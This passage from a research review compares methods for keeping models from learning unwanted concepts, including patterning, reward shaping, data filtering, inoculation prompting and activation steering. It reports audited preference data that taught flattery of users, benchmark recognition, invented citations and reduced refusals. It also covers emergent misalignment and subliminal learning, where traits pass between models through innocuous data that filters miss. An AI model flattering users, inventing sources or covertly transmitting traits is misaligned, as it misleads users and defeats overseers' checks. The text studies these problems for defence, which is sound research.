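The audit also found faults in Dolci. Some pairs rewarded compliance with unsafe requests, and after DPO the model did refuse harmful requests less often. Others taught it to flatter users who proposed speculative physics, to recognise which benchmark a question came from, or to add links, almost all of them invented, to answers on sensitive subjects.

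The content of ordinary preference data can thus predict its effect on a model very well, without sampling the posterior. But this task is easier than patterning, because the audit only predicts what a model will learn from a dataset as it stands, where the labels directly reward the features being counted. Patterning has to predict how the result would change if the examples were weighted differently. The researchers also drew their test prompts from Dolci, so the figure of 0.9 does not measure out-of-distribution behaviour.

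### Stopping a model from learning a concept

Once an audit has found an unwanted concept, developers have to do something about it. Bhalla and colleagues compared four methods, starting from a standard result about training on rewards. If training maximises a reward $r$ while penalising departures from the starting model $\pi_0$, the best final model is

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right),$$

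where $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the response and $\beta$ the strength of the penalty. With $\beta = 1$, a response whose reward is higher by 1 becomes 2.7 times as likely, relative to its competitor, as it was before.

Suppose 0.4 of that advantage comes from emojis. Reward shaping subtracts a score for the concept from the reward, which leaves an advantage of 0.6 and a factor of only 1.8. The other methods try to achieve the same thing indirectly:

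- Data filtering removes the tokens or examples that express the concept.
- Inoculation prompting adds an instruction that asks for the concept during training, so that the model attributes the concept to the instruction. Developers leave the instruction out when the model is in use.
- Activation steering pushes the model's activations towards the concept during training, so that the parameters have less reason to change.

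The researchers first planted traits in the data by rewriting responses to 5% of the prompts. The traits included cheerfulness, formality, overconfidence and a habit of bringing up goblins. All four methods reduced them, but filtering out individual tokens was less reliable for broad traits such as cheerfulness, which can run through a whole response. Mentions of goblins depend on particular words, which a filter can find.

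By contrast, token filtering and reward shaping worked best on formatting that the model had picked up from the unmodified data, such as bold type, emojis and tables. Both reduced general accuracy only slightly. However, trying to remove one kind of formatting usually reduced the others too. Filters built on sparse autoencoder features were more precise but removed less formatting overall.

For safety, the team tested four models with 7 billion to 70 billion parameters. Reward shaping was the only method that fairly consistently raised refusals of harmful requests while keeping refusals of harmless ones down. They explain that filtering can at best remove a signal from the data, whereas shaping can push the model further than the data would. Patterning could in principle do this too, by giving helpful examples extra weight and swapping the labels of harmful ones. But its simpler target taught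 the reward model to prefer refusals on harmless prompts.

### When content does not reveal the effect

Some training data has effects that are hard to predict from reading it. In emergent misalignment, a model trained on bad examples from one narrow subject, such as risky financial advice, starts to behave badly on other subjects too. A reader could see that the advice is bad, and a filter could remove it, but the spread to other subjects is surprising.

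Singular learning theory suggests a possible reason. A rule such as "give bad advice" might be simpler for the network than "give bad advice about money and good advice about everything else". If so, the posterior would favour the broad rule even if both fit the training data. Soligo and colleagues make a similar claim in the title of their 2026 paper, *Emergent misalignment is easy, narrow misalignment is hard*. Researchers could test this explanation by comparing the estimated LLCs of a narrowly misaligned network and a broadly misaligned one on the same data.

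The evidence comes from artificial cases, and *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* warns that a model trained on one subject may be a poor guide to a model trained on a broad mixture. The paper also shows that the effects can be detected by inspecting the model. An AI agent given the activation differences described above, for models that included misaligned ones, identified the broad aim of the training more than twice as well as agents that could only question the models. It did this without access to the training data and without sampling parameters.

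Subliminal learning is a harder case for any filter. A model with some trait generates data unrelated to the trait, and a second model acquires the trait by training on that data. In the usual demonstration, a preference for an animal passes from one model to another through lists of numbers. *Stronger Encoding of Hidden Signals* (2026) tested the original procedure on four models with roughly 3 billion to 7 billion parameters and found a meaningful effect in only one. A stronger variant worked in all four and also made particular false or harmful statements more probable, although their probability remained low.

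Researchers disagree about the mechanism. Zur and colleagues locate it in the network's output layer, where raising the probability of one token also raises that of unrelated tokens. Schrodi and colleagues point to places in the text where several continuations are equally plausible. A trait can influence which one is chosen, and these small effects add up over many examples. If they are right, no single example carries much of the trait, and a person or program that reads the examples one by one will find nothing wrong.

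This is the clearest case of a pattern that runs through many examples. Patterning could in principle handle it, with the trait as the observable, but each example's effect may be smaller than the sampling error. Neither of the two patterning papers attempts this.

### Is filtering too crude?

The evidence partly supports Wang and Murfet's claim. Besides the broad traits that token filtering handled poorly, Bhalla and colleagues found a behaviour that persisted after they filtered out whole examples. Training on Dolci led the model to write questionable fan fiction, so they searched for characteristic phrases and removed the preference pairs responsible. DPO on the remaining pairs still increased the behaviour somewhat. They then found a much larger group of such texts in the data from the earlier stage of training, and they suspect that less obvious, related preference pairs had amplified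 what the model already knew.

An influence measurement might have found those related pairs, because it ranks examples by effect rather than wording. But it could not have removed what the model learned in the earlier stage, and if limited to the preference data, it would not have shown where the behaviour came from.

Other failures would probably be just as hard for patterning. The team tried to suppress four behaviours that appeared only on certain kinds of prompt, and even with the best method for each, only the drop in invented links was statistically reliable. General sycophancy hardly changed. The model was already sycophantic before DPO, and the preference data contained few clear examples that could make it more or less so. Stronger reward shaping only returned sycophancy to about its earlier level, and strengthening it further lowered general accuracy. In patterning's terms, sycophancy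 is a weakly coupled mode, so the equation would require very large changes in weight, and the theory offers no way round this.

Wang and Murfet are also right that filtering can cause collateral damage, as the formatting experiment shows. Patterning causes it too, but developers can limit the damage by adding observables, as they did for harmless prompts with the reward model's finer target. Filtering doesn't offer this option, but any method that produces a table of effects could.

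### Patterning against simpler methods

Neither patterning paper directly compares its method with a content filter or with influence-based selection such as LESS. Wang and colleagues tested only one simpler data-based method, their untuned correction for length. The audit by Bhalla and colleagues has not been part of such a comparison either.

The nearest thing to a controlled comparison is with SteerRM, the method that switches off formatting features. Wang and colleagues list results for both methods on reward models built from the same two base models. These are the changes in RM-Bench accuracy, in percentage points:

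| Base model | Method | Easy | Normal | Hard | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | Patterning, three observables | −17.7 | −1.3 | +16.0 | −1.0 |
| Gemma 2 2B | SteerRM | −4.3 | −0.1 | +5.7 | +0.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Patterning, three observables | −2.1 | −0.3 | +2.8 | +0.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | SteerRM | −5.0 | −0.8 | +9.2 | +1.2 |

On Gemma, patterning raised Hard accuracy nearly three times as much as SteerRM did, but it lowered Easy accuracy, and SteerRM did slightly better overall. On Llama, SteerRM did better on both Hard and overall accuracy. Patterning was at a disadvantage because its weights came from measurements on a different model, Gemma 2 9B, whereas SteerRM used features from each model's own base. The reward models also differed in their preference training. Still, SteerRM needs no retraining, so a developer who already has a suitable sparse autoencoder would have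 good reason to try it first.

Data constructed to counter style bias has also done well. The OffsetBias project produced one such set of preference pairs, and its Llama-based reward model scores 56.9% on Hard and 71.3% overall, compared with 56.6% and 66.4% for the 9-billion-parameter Gemma model after patterning. Developers who can describe a bias can therefore reach similar Hard accuracy with examples constructed against it. These scores do not show that OffsetBias is the better method, because the base models and the rest of the data differ.

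This approach also has some theoretical support. Moya and colleagues proved in 2026, for a simple class of models, that preference training picks up irrelevant features that correlate with preferred responses. Adding pairs of equally good responses that differ only in such a feature, and marking them as ties, makes the model rely on the feature less without harming what it learns about quality. For length bias, these pairs would be equally good answers of different lengths.

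So far, patterning has not beaten a well-tuned simpler method. But nearly all the simpler methods require someone to name the unwanted concept, find examples of it, or construct examples against it. In the bracket experiment, Wang and Murfet changed which rule networks learned using only examples that both rules label correctly, which no one attempted in the larger studies. Subliminal learning would make a good test on larger models, since the examples look harmless and filtering by content should fail. Researchers could give classical influence functions and patterning the same data and the same amount of computation, then compare how much of the trait each removes and judge whether sampling the posterior is worth the computation it requires.
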